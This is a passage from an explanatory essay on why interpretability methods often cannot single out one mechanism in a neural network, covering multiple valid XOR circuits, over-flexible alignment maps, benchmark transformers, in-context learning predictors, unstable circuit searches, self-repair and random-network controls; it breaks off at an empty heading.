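In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained a very small multilayer perceptron on XOR, the logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations in both directions, from circuit to algorithm and from algorithm to circuit.

A search that started from circuits found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. To interpret a circuit, an analyst must also decide which activations of each unit count as 0 and which as 1, and this determines the logical operation the unit performs. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are on. With a cutoff at 0.5 the unit computes OR, and with a cutoff at 1.5 it computes AND. If high activations stand for 0 instead of 1, these become NOR and NAND. Any of these interpretations is acceptable as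 long as the interpretations of later units are consistent with it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, which makes about 45,500 explanations in all.

Starting from algorithms gave the same kind of result. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms, and both aligned perfectly with the network. A mapping specifies which units hold each of an algorithm's intermediate values, and it is minimal if it needs every unit it includes. Together, the two algorithms had 159 perfect minimal mappings to the network.

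Larger networks generally had more valid explanations. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but usually not to one. Exhaustive search isn't feasible for much larger networks, because the number of circuits grows too fast. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output has 18 connections, which gives 262,144 subsets to test. With four units in each hidden layer, there are 28 connections and about 268 million subsets.

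### What a Bayesian comparison would return

All 159 mappings predict every output correctly, so they have equal likelihoods if the analyst assumes the same error rate for each. More tests of the same kind leave their relative probabilities unchanged, as with candidates A and C in the ten-prompt example.

The choice among them therefore depends only on the prior. With a flat prior over the 45,500 circuit explanations, each has a posterior probability of about 0.00002. If the analyst halves the prior for every extra connection, a perfect circuit with ten connections is eight times as probable as one with thirteen, but perfect circuits of the same size remain tied. The factor of eight comes only from the analyst's preference for small circuits.

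Comparing the two algorithms is more complicated because the evidence for each is an average over all the places where its variables could be. Suppose 106 of the 159 perfect mappings belonged to one algorithm and 53 to the other, and the analyst had started with the same number of possible mappings for each, all equally probable. Once testing had ruled out the imperfect mappings, the Bayes factor would settle at 2. An analyst could mistake this for weak evidence about which algorithm the network uses, when it only reflects that one algorithm fits in twice as many places as the other.

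He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out when data can settle a claim about a mechanism. They define an information distance $D^*$, the KL divergence per trial between the true mechanism's data and the data from the closest mechanism for which the claim is false, using the most informative mix of the available experiments. If $D^*$ is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, establishing it with an error rate of at most $\alpha$ takes an average of at least

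$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. One of their examples compares a recurrent network of four noisy units with a chain that has no feedback. At the delay they tested, the two have exactly the same relation between input and output, so $D^*$ is zero for any experiment that only sets the input and reads the output. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the true network after about 17 trials. Recording all four units takes about four trials.

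Recording only some of the units can leave candidates tied. In a related network with two unrecorded units, the recordings depend only on the product of those units' reliabilities, just as only the product $ab$ mattered for two connections in series. Setting one of the unrecorded units to a chosen value, even once, breaks the tie.

He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether the number of 1s in a sequence so far was odd or even. They tested every set of hidden units by replacing its activations with those from a different sequence. A set passed if the network then continued from the other sequence's answer more than 90% of the time. All 30 networks were 100% accurate, but the smallest passing set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

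Some claims can be established even when several sets pass. An analyst needs only one passing set to show that some set of at most three units is enough. The number of interventions needed depends on how far that set's true success rate is above the threshold. With an error rate of 5% and only one passing set, the formula gives a minimum of 42 interventions if the true success rate is 99%, and about 5,200 if it is 91%. Showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set.

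### More demanding tests on one network

Some ties in the XOR search may exist only because the tests were too easy. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a 2026 post by a writer who uses the name unruly abstractions, applies four further tests to a tiny XOR network. Each test runs the network on an original input and a different one, then moves activations from either the circuit or the rest of the network from one run into the other.

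| Test | What the analyst moves | The circuit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The circuit's original activations, into the other run | The original output returns |
| Necessity | The circuit's activations from the other run, into the original run | The original output disappears |
| Completeness | The rest of the network's original activations, into the other run | The original output does not return |
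| Independence | The rest of the network's activations from the other run, into the original run | The original output remains |

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. The tests for completeness and independence, which change the part of the network outside the circuit, separated the candidates, and one set of units scored highest on both. But that set can be wired in several ways, and the best wirings all had the same scores. The tests therefore identified the units but not the connections between them. This result comes from a single network with four possible inputs.

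### Maps that can align anything

The choice of map between network and algorithm can create ties on a much larger scale. Distributed alignment search applies a function $\phi$ to a layer's activations, swaps some of the resulting coordinates between two inputs, and applies $\phi^{-1}$ to convert the result back to activations. Usually $\phi$ is a rotation, because researchers assume the network stores each value along particular directions, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation.

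In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues allow $\phi$ to be any invertible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
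- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's values.
- The network solves the task.

Since every layer's activations identify the input, $\phi$ can work like a lookup table that maps each input's activations to the values the algorithm would have computed for that input. After a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ only has to return activations from which the remaining layers produce the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption ensures that such activations exist. The map itself then implements the algorithm, so the perfect alignment is no evidence that the network does.

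The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can find such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. In their main task, a network receives four vectors and outputs true if the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, algorithms that first compute whether a pair matches were much less well aligned with the third layer than with earlier ones. An analyst could have taken this as evidence of where the network does that computation. With nonlinear maps, the alignment was nearly perfect in all three layers. In networks with random weights, IIA could still exceed 80%. Training failed for one algorithm, which copies the first vector. IIA stayed around 50%, probably because the map was too small.

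They then tested indirect object identification in language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order in which the two names appear. The models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learn the task, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them. With random weights, alignment was perfect at every size. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map achieved nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

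One reply is that causal abstraction becomes informative again when the analyst restricts the map, and the results partly support this. With a rotation, IIA in the largest model roughly followed the model's own accuracy and approached 100% only at the end of training, so a high score depended on what the network had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this argument intuitively persuasive but can't justify it formally. They also note that the rotation's IIA sometimes exceeded the network's accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task.

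Another restriction is to test the map on new cases. IIA was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training sentences, although the maps did generalize to unseen sentences with familiar names. A map that works like a lookup table should fail on new names, so testing on them is a useful check.

In a Bayesian comparison, the restriction on maps would be part of the prior. If the analyst allows only rotations, an algorithm gains evidence when its values lie along fixed directions in the network. If the analyst spreads the prior over a very flexible class of maps, every algorithm has some that fit perfectly, and the evidence depends on how much prior probability those maps receive. Either way, the result depends on an assumption about how networks store information. Restricting the map also doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect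 mappings in their XOR network without using an elaborate nonlinear map.

### Known networks in place of the brain

Neuroscientists often rank artificial networks by how well the networks' activations predict recordings from an animal's visual cortex, and sometimes infer from the ranking what kind of architecture the brain has. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this inference in *System Identification of Neural Systems* by replacing the brain with an artificial network of known architecture and checking whether that architecture ranked first.

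The comparison used six architectures: three convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image; CORnet-S, which has feedback connections; a transformer; and an MLP-Mixer, which mixes information between image patches without attention. The target had the same architecture as one of the candidates, though its random starting weights were different in all but one case. There was no measurement noise. The comparison was therefore close to M-closed and much easier than a real one.

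One score measured how well linear regression predicted each target unit's responses from a candidate's activations. It ranked the right architecture first for most target layers, but ranked a wrong one first for several layers in three of the six targets. For example, it ranked CORnet-S first for some layers of ResNet18, a convolutional network without feedback, so an analyst who trusted the ranking would have wrongly inferred feedback connections.

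The other score, centred kernel alignment, compares two networks by which images each one represents similarly. It always ranked the right architecture first, sometimes by a small margin. The margins grew when Han and colleagues used every unit in the target instead of a sample of 3,000. Even for early layers, photographs and realistic synthetic objects distinguished the candidates better than textures and noise, which were the standard images for comparing models of the early visual areas.

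They also left the exact target out of the candidates and asked only whether it used convolution or attention. They did this for three targets, with 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers as candidates. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly in 15 target layers with centred kernel alignment and in 10 with regression. An analyst with only a few candidates from each group could easily have chosen the wrong operation.

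Better recordings alone may not solve this. AlexNet, one of the convolutional networks, predicted the recordings from monkeys about as well as it predicted another AlexNet trained from different starting weights. If even a model with the correct architecture scores no higher than that, the brain could differ greatly from AlexNet without lowering AlexNet's score. Han and colleagues suggest designing images to which particular architectures should respond differently. For example, a network with only local connections should show no interaction between distant parts of an image.

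Later work has made some progress with similarity scores. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They built a transformer for each algorithm and trained 100 variants of it with different architectures and weights, all at least 96% accurate.

Their method takes a variant of one network and tests whether its activations are more similar to the original network's or to those of a second network. If the two networks use the same algorithm, each should be closer about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the original is always closer, the score is 0. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

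Comparing many implementations of each algorithm revealed a difference that a single comparison could miss. The method determines whether two networks share an algorithm, but not which algorithm it is. An analyst could identify it by comparing the network with reference implementations of each candidate, but only if the right algorithm were among the candidates. The method creates variants of a network by altering its irrelevant components, so for an ordinary trained network, the analyst also has to know which components those are.

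*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tests a different score, prediction error, on a simulated zebrafish with known circuitry. When the models received past neural activity but not the sensory input, predicting that activity would stay the same gave a low error. The true model was then practically impossible to identify by its error, because a model could lower its error by guessing the missing input well.

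### Networks built around a known algorithm

Researchers have also built transformers with a specified mechanism to test circuit-finding methods. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into a transformer that carries it out, so the analyst knows what each component does. However, most of the weights and activations are zero, unlike those of a trained network. A method could succeed on such a network simply because it contains so little else that could be mistaken for the circuit.

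In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification. They assigned each part of the algorithm to a component of the transformer. During training, they swapped activations in the algorithm and the transformer together and penalized the transformer whenever the two outputs differed. Because components outside the intended circuit could still affect the answer, they also swapped activations in those components and penalized any change in the output. They trained the main 16 models until both kinds of swap gave the intended result every time on held-out inputs.

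They then ran five circuit-finding methods on these 16 models. One of the best, ACDC, removes a connection if interfering with it has little effect on the output. Edge attribution patching, which estimates those effects from gradients, did poorly in its basic form but well when it averaged gradients along a path between two inputs.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports more recent results on 16 InterpBench cases. Its own method, CircuitLasso, made an average of about 2.3 errors per case, of which 1.90 (about 81%) were missed true connections. The improved form of attribution patching made about 2.2 errors per case, of which 1.65 (about 75%) were missed connections. Even one missing connection can matter, since a circuit without it may carry out a different algorithm.

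A failure in such a test can come from the search or from the score that guides it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) constructs pairs of candidate circuits of the same size, one better than the other, and checks whether a score can rank the worse one higher. This procedure, which is close to a model-recovery test, involves no search, so any wrong ranking comes from the score.

The mechanism in these networks is also not known for certain. Training ensures that the intended algorithm passes the swap tests, but Méloux and colleagues found that two algorithms can pass such tests in the same network. The extra penalty in InterpBench rules out input-dependent contributions from components outside the circuit, but it doesn't show that the components inside have only one valid interpretation.

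### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that incompatible explanations may not be a problem, depending on what the explanation is for. On this pragmatic view, several explanations are acceptable if each one lets an analyst predict the network's behavior and control it. An engineer who only needs to know how the XOR network responds to its four inputs can use any of the 85 circuits. Incompatible explanations remain a problem if the goal is to understand how the network works, and for that case Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria or several kinds of test.

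The pragmatic view is reasonable when the tied explanations agree on every question the analyst will ask. But controlling a network often involves questions that the original tests did not cover. For example, suppose a network has two redundant routes that produce the same behaviour, and each of the tied circuits contains a different one. Either circuit is good enough for predicting the network's ordinary behaviour, but an analyst who disables one route to stop the behaviour will find that it continues through the other.

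*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether competing circuits were interchangeable in this sense. It varied seven defensible choices in the circuit search and found that the resulting circuits did not function in the same way. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that such alternatives were common when a language model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence. An analyst who relies on the pragmatic reply therefore has to check that the tied circuits predict the same results for the planned interventions, because agreement on the original task doesn't guarantee this.

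## What trained transformers show

Exhaustive search is infeasible for most trained transformers, so analysts rely on an approximate search for circuits or a short list of candidate algorithms. The best examples of such lists come from research on in-context learning, a network's ability to adapt to a task from examples in its input without changing its weights.

### Two predictors for in-context learning

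Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on three kinds of problem:

- Balls and urns: an urn holds several types of ball in unknown proportions, and the network predicts each draw from the earlier ones.
- Linear regression: the network sees pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden linear rule and predicts the next output.
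- Classification: the network sees noisy items with labels of 0 or 1, then has to label another noisy copy of one of them.

Before training, the researchers fixed a set of $D$ tasks (urns, rules or labelled items), with $D$ ranging from 4 to 4,096. They then compared the transformer's outputs with those of two ideal predictors that apply Bayes' rule with different priors. The memorizing predictor's prior covers only the $D$ training tasks, and it calculates the probability that each one produced the current sequence. The generalizing predictor's prior is the distribution from which those tasks were drawn, so it treats every sequence as if it could come from a new task.

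Suppose the balls are red or blue, and the network trained on two urns, one 80% red and the other 20% red. After three red balls and one blue, the memorizing predictor gives the 80% urn a probability of 0.94, so it predicts red with probability 0.76. The generalizing predictor starts by treating every proportion of red as equally likely, so it predicts red with probability $(3+1)/(4+2)$, or 0.67.

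At intermediate values of $D$, the transformers first behaved like the generalizing predictor and later like the memorizing one. Wurgaft and colleagues model the output as a weighted average of the two, with a weight $w$ on the memorizing predictor:

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}},\qquad \eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the two predictors, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. The free parameters are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The equation has the form of log posterior odds, with a log Bayes factor that grows during training and a prior that penalizes complexity. The memorizing predictor must store all $D$ tasks, so the prior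 penalizes it more, and its lower loss outweighs this penalty only later in training.

The researchers fitted the three parameters to checkpoints from eleven training runs at a time, using 80% of the combinations of $N$ and $D$ and testing on the rest. They did this for 72 combinations of problem, network width, sequence length and task dimension. The mean $R^2$ was 0.97 for linear regression, the mean agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for balls and urns. The model also predicted that the time before memorization takes over would grow superlinearly with $D$. The measured times did, although the last two were longer than predicted.

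This is a very good fit for three parameters. Here $w$ describes how the network is supposed to weigh two ways of predicting, not the analyst's posterior probability that the network contains a memorizing mechanism. The researchers chose the parameters that minimized the prediction error and did not compute the evidence for this account against a rival one.

They checked whether two predictors were enough. Early in training, no mixture of the two matches the network, so they applied the model only once the best mixture's error had fallen close to its minimum. For balls and urns, this meant within 20% of the range between the lowest and highest errors. Some checkpoints would meet this relative standard even if every mixture fitted badly, so the close fit to the outputs supports the candidate set more strongly than the threshold does. They also clipped their measure of the network's position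 between the two predictors to the range from 0 to 1. Values outside this range were rare but noticeable, and could indicate a missing candidate, such as a predictor that always gives the average, which a network may do early in training on linear regression.

### What a good fit to outputs leaves open

In the urn example, suppose the transformer gives red a probability of 0.74. A mixture with three quarters of the weight on the memorizing predictor gives this value. A network that has memorized no urns and only counts colours, adding 1/12 to each count instead of 1, gives it too. The two explanations can be distinguished on other sequences. For example, after four red balls and no blue ones, the mixture predicts red with probability 0.81 and the counting rule with probability 0.98.

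More outputs can rule out a different predictor, but they can't distinguish two mechanisms that compute the same predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues note that earlier work on classification found an induction head, a circuit that looks for earlier occurrences of the current item and copies what followed. Their own one-layer transformer for the balls-and-urns task never forms an induction head, but it also comes to match the generalizing predictor. The label "generalizing" therefore covers networks with different mechanisms. The researchers say they do not explain how a transformer computes or combines the two predictions.

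### Four predictors and the circuits behind them

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, added a search for circuits. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from $K$ Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. Each chain had ten states, and its transition probabilities stayed fixed throughout training. The researchers compared the network with four predictors:

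| Predictor | What it takes from the sequence | How it predicts the next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | How often each state occurs | Uses those frequencies |
| 2-Gen | How often each state follows the current one | Uses those frequencies |
| 1-Mem | How often each state occurs | Infers which training chain is active and uses its stored probabilities |
| 2-Mem | How often each state follows each other state | Infers which training chain is active and uses its stored probabilities |

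At almost every stage of training and value of $K$, the network's outputs were close to those of one of the four candidates. With few chains, the closest candidate changed during training from 1-Gen to 1-Mem and then to 2-Mem. With more than about 94, it changed abruptly from 1-Gen to 2-Gen. Gibson and colleagues estimate that the network would still eventually memorize the chains unless there were more than about 7,000. With many chains, 1-Gen and 1-Mem both give nearly equal probabilities to all ten states, so outputs close to one candidate's are also close to the other's.

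To find the circuits, the researchers divided the network into 23 connections. They replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average over 512 sequences and measured the change in the output. They kept the connections with large effects, cut all the others at once, and then checked whether adding or removing single connections made a difference.

The circuit behind 2-Gen is an induction head. Its first attention layer adds information about the preceding state to each position. The second attends to positions where the preceding state matches the current one and averages the states at those positions. The circuit behind 2-Mem also begins by pairing each state with the one before it, but a multilayer perceptron then turns each pair into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. The average, called a task vector, identifies the chain,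 and a final perceptron combines it with the current state to make the prediction.

The researchers tested this account with an interchange intervention. They inserted the task vector from a chain B sequence while the network was processing a chain A sequence, and the network then predicted with B's transition probabilities. The same swap gave similar results in a 1-Mem network, so it supports the existence of a task vector but doesn't show which statistics the network used to build it. Attention patterns help identify those statistics, because the first layer focuses on the preceding state in 2-Mem and spreads its attention over the whole sequence in 1-Mem.

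Tracing the circuits thus links each predictor to particular operations, and knowing these operations makes it possible to predict the effects of interventions. It also led the researchers to a second mechanism for 2-Gen. They built a reduced network with only the parts needed to embed pairs, average them and decode the result. Although this network can't form an induction head, it came close to the 2-Gen predictions when trained on enough chains with a task vector of at least about 100 numbers (one for each possible transition).

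Suppose the current state has occurred ten times before, and state B followed it six times. The 2-Gen predictor adds one to the count for each of the ten possible next states, so it gives B a probability of $(6+1)/(10+10)=0.35$. An induction head computes this by attending to the ten positions that followed the current state. An averaging mechanism summarizes every transition in the sequence, then reads off those from the current state. If both compute 2-Gen exactly, only an intervention can distinguish them. Making the second attention layer attend equally to all positions would work, because it would disable the induction head and leave the averaging mechanism intact.

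The circuits are less certain than the match to the four predictors. The researchers traced the 2-Mem circuit in a network trained on 32 chains. In 2-Mem networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, the corresponding circuit performed poorly on its own, and adding single connections helped only a little. Swapping task vectors still worked in these networks, so the general description seems to hold even though the small circuit is incomplete. The 2-Gen circuit routes its signals through a perceptron, which a textbook induction head doesn't need, but Gibson and colleagues regard the two as functionally equivalent.

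They also found that the data and architecture do not always determine the mechanism. Near the threshold of 94 chains, they trained 64 networks that differed only in their random seeds. Some formed an induction head early, and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. When they slowed only the learning of attention to the preceding state, the threshold roughly doubled. This does not change the losses or complexities of the ideal predictors, so an equation like Wurgaft and colleagues' could fit the new threshold only with new parameter values. That equation also gives one weight for each combination of $N$ and $D$, so it could not produce both outcomes at the threshold. The two studies used different tasks, but the comparison suggests that a model can predict typical behaviour well without capturing what determines the mechanism a particular network learns.

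Because Gibson and colleagues had designed the source of their data, they could show that statistics of more than two neighbouring states would not improve the best general prediction for long sequences. This helped them choose candidates, but nobody has a comparable argument for ordinary text.

### Hypothesis tests of published circuits

Research on language models usually begins with a circuit that someone has found. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a 2024 study, researchers applied formal statistical tests to six circuits from the literature. Two belonged to transformers that Tracr had compiled from short programs, so the correct circuit was known. The others came from trained transformers and perform these tasks:

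- Induction: complete a repeated name, such as "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs".
- Docstring: give the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
- Indirect object identification: name the person who receives something.
- Greater-than: complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

The strictest tests check what should be true of an ideal circuit. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full network should each do better than the other on half of the prompts, give or take ten percentage points. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the scores of what remains are statistically independent of the full network's scores. The minimality test looks for unnecessary connections. It adds a random path to the circuit, measures the effect of removing a connection from that path, and repeats this many times to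 set a standard for irrelevance.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

No circuit from a trained transformer passed the equivalence test. The two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 Small, while the induction and docstring circuits came from much smaller transformers. Removing about half of the connections from the greater-than circuit, or about a fifth from the other GPT-2 circuit, did not make it less faithful.

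These circuits were still much better than random ones. In a more lenient test, both GPT-2 circuits reproduced the network's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of its connections, and the induction and docstring circuits did better than random circuits containing 30%.

Failures in the equivalence and independence tests are more informative than passes. Both tests assume that the circuit is ideal unless there is strong evidence against it, so a defective circuit can easily pass when the sample is small. If the full network did better than the circuit on 70% of prompts overall, then at a 5% significance level the circuit would pass the equivalence test about 89% of the time with 20 prompts, but would almost always fail with 500. The researchers did not measure how often their tests miss a defective circuit.

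They also found a problem with judging a circuit by the damage its removal does. When they replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, removing the published greater-than circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the model. The same happened with the indirect object identification circuit. The effect disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead, so it depended on the ablation method.

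### Circuits that change with the data and the settings

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* examined whether a circuit search would return the same circuit again, which testing one circuit does not show. It covered GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on indirect object identification, greater-than and subject–verb agreement tasks.

The effect of a single connection varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of each connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half the mean. Circuit searches usually rely on faster gradient-based estimates, and the standard deviation of those estimates often exceeded their mean. Averaging over prompts reduces the error. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts is typically off by about 10%. This is accurate enough for a connection with a large effect, but one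 near the cut-off for inclusion can easily move in or out of the circuit.

The researchers repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random from the original prompts with repeats allowed. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, equivalent to two circuits of 100 connections sharing 72. New prompts from the same source gave 0.79, and paraphrased prompts 0.80. A bootstrap sample omits more than a third of the original prompts, which may partly explain why it gave the lowest overlap.

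Changing the search settings had larger effects in some cases. The researchers tried seven combinations of settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model and compared each circuit with a median circuit for the task. Circuit error is again the share of prompts on which the circuit and the network disagree.

| Task | Connections in the circuit | Circuit error | Lowest Jaccard index with the median circuit |
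|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 10 to 33 | 0.19 to 0.41 | 0.086 |
| Indirect object identification | 3 to 12 | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.071 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 16 to 25 | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.531 |

On the greater-than task, one combination of settings returned a circuit of 28 connections with an error of 0.19, and another returned a circuit of 10 connections with an error of 0.20. The two circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). An analyst who ran only one of these searches would have had no reason to suspect that the other circuit existed.

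The instability in indirect object identification is different. Every circuit there disagrees with the network on at least 69% of prompts, so none of the candidates reproduces the behaviour. Small chance differences can then determine which one ranks first under given settings, as they did for the fair coin when the only candidates were 0.4 and 0.6.

The researchers warn that instability does not prove non-identifiability. Some of it comes from small samples and approximate estimates, and better methods could reduce it.

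### Different circuits for the same computation

Circuits with different connections may also carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task. The prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, later repeats A B C, and the network has to produce D. The researchers sorted tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) into four bands by how often they occurred in the training data. In each of five Pythia language models, they ran the search three times for each band and three times for a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits.

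Circuits from different bands had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. An analyst could have inferred from this that the models copy rare and common tokens in different ways. But connections found only in one band's circuits also improved performance on the other bands, so they did not seem specialized. This result alone is also consistent with two separate mechanisms that both work for every band. Stronger evidence for a single mechanism comes from the connections shared by most bands, which recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The computation also still worked after internal activations were swapped between bands.

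A negative result like this could mean that the method can't detect real differences. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task that requires two rules. On one cue, the network must copy from the prompt, and on another, it must ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the same search and transfer tests detected the difference. In the copying task, the transfer tests could reliably detect an advantage of about one to three percentage points in accuracy. They could not detect differences between token positions or between features within a component.

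The result also depends on which connections count as part of the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from a selected component, including those the search did not select. Keeping these extra connections raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore pass a faithfulness test because of connections that are not part of the hypothesis.

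### When one task has several mechanisms

An analyst can also go wrong by assuming that all prompts for a task use the same circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Franco et al., 2026) searched for a separate circuit for each prompt in indirect object identification and found that the circuits fell into recurring families. Some of the instability in task-level circuits may therefore come from averaging over prompts that the network handles differently.

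Suppose connection 1 has an effect of 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, and connection 2 has the reverse pattern. Each has an average effect of 0.5. If an analyst draws 100 prompts at random and keeps connections with an average effect of at least 0.55, they will keep only connection 1 about 18% of the time, only connection 2 about 18% of the time, and neither otherwise. None of these results describes the network, which uses connection 1 on half of the prompts and connection 2 on the other half.

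A search that averages effects over prompts assumes that the same mechanism handles every prompt, much as a fixed-effects analysis in DCM assumes that the same model holds for every person. An analyst could avoid this assumption by grouping the prompts before averaging.

### How self-repair lets several circuits pass

After an ablation, other components sometimes take over part of the disabled component's function, which researchers call self-repair. Unlike ordinary redundancy, in which two routes are always active, self-repair can involve a backup component that contributes little until the main one is disabled.

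Suppose a network scores the right name 4 units higher than the wrong one. Head 1 contributes 3 of those units, and the rest of the network contributes 1. Head 2 normally contributes nothing, but it contributes 2 units when head 1 is disabled.

| Heads disabled | Preference for the right name | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| Head 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Head 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 3 |

An analyst who disables one head at a time would conclude that head 1 contributes 1 unit and head 2 contributes nothing. Disabling both shows that together they contribute 3 units.

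Self-repair also lets different circuits pass the same test. If the preference is zero for an empty circuit, a circuit with head 1 and the rest of the network has a faithfulness of 1. A circuit with head 2 in place of head 1 has a faithfulness of 0.75, although head 2 does nothing in the intact network, because ablating head 1 to isolate the circuit activates head 2 as a backup. If head 2 compensated fully, the two circuits would have the same faithfulness.

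Many automated searches remove connections one at a time, so the result can depend on small differences in their measured effects. Once the search removes one of two interchangeable connections, the other becomes essential and stays. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites redundant and compensating routes as one reason searches on different inputs keep different connections. It doesn't measure how much of the variation comes from self-repair, which would require disabling the suspected backups together with the main components.

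### Random networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after an fMRI study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The paper reports an equivalent result for neural networks, in which a sentiment probe succeeded on a language model with random weights.

A probe can succeed on a random network because the network still turns different words into different activations. A probe trained on labelled reviews can learn which activations tend to go with "dull" and which with "delightful". The probe then learns about sentiment from the labels, while the network only passes on information about the words.

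The control is to repeat the analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights. Suppose a sentiment probe is right 85% of the time on the trained network, and on a hundred randomized versions it averages 70% and never exceeds 74%. The relevant baseline is then the 70% that the input and the probe can produce without training the network, rather than the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common labels. A score of 72% on the trained network would be no evidence that it had learned to represent sentiment.

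Even the 15-point gain suggests only that training made sentiment easier to read from the activations. Showing that the network uses this information requires an intervention. The same intervention should also be tried on a random network as a control, because sufficiently flexible maps can align an algorithm with that network too.

### Telling a missing candidate from a tie

Resolving non-identifiability requires an experiment for which the candidate mechanisms predict different results. Misspecification means that all the candidates are wrong, so fixing it also requires adding a better one.

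| Finding | Main problem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An induction head and an averaging circuit can both compute 2-Gen | Non-identifiability | Their outputs are the same, but an intervention on attention separates them |
| Circuits from trained transformers fail the equivalence test | Misspecification | The rest of the network affects performance in ways the circuit omits |
| Searches find different connections for rare and common tokens | Non-identifiability | The circuits work on one another's inputs and share a core that does nearly all the work |
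| Prompts for one task use different circuits | Misspecification | Every candidate assumes one circuit for all prompts |
| A probe succeeds on a random network | Non-identifiability | Success is likely whether or not the network has learned the property |

The searches find largely the same shared core, so the tie between circuits for rare and common tokens matters only to an analyst who wants to know the exact connections.

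Self-repair involves both problems. On ordinary prompts, a circuit that uses the main head and one that uses a fully effective backup give the same answers, so those data can't distinguish them. A hypothesis that includes only one of the heads, with a fixed contribution, is also misspecified. It has no rule for activating head 2 when head 1 fails, so it mispredicts at least one row of the ablation table.

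The two greater-than circuits in Llama also show both problems. They have almost equal errors and share three connections, so the usual score can't distinguish them. Each also differs from the network on about a fifth of the prompts. Even if an experiment broke the tie, the selected circuit would still leave out part of what the network does.

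## Tests and repairs for a wrong candidate set

Posterior model probabilities sum to one even when every candidate is wrong, so an analyst needs other evidence to detect a missing mechanism. Some methods test the candidates directly against the data. Others allow for wrong candidates by making the probabilities less extreme or by helping the analyst choose a more revealing experiment.

### Comparing simulated data with real data

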